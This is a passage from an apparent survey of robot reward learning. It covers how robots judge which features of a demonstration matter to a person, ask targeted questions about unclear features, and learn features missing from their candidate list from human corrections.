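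A robot can also ask the demonstrator about doubtful inputs. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature i a number βᵢ for how consistently the demonstrator attends to it. If a person carries a mug sometimes high and sometimes low, β for height is small. The height may not matter to them, or they may have paid too little attention to it while demonstrating. Removing height would treat these two cases alike. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) detects such unclear features and uses them to correct the robot's initial reward estimate, then directs the person's attention to them when asking for preferences.

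Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they cannot check whether a feature missing from the list matters. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that the chosen features limit which rewards a robot can learn. In its approach, a person who notices an error can teach the robot the missing feature separately, before the robot updates the reward. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that a robot should not be limited to its list of features when a person's corrections match none of them, and develops a method that needs no list. This avoids leaving out a relevant feature from the start, but the robot must then learn from the data which parts of the state are irrelevant.
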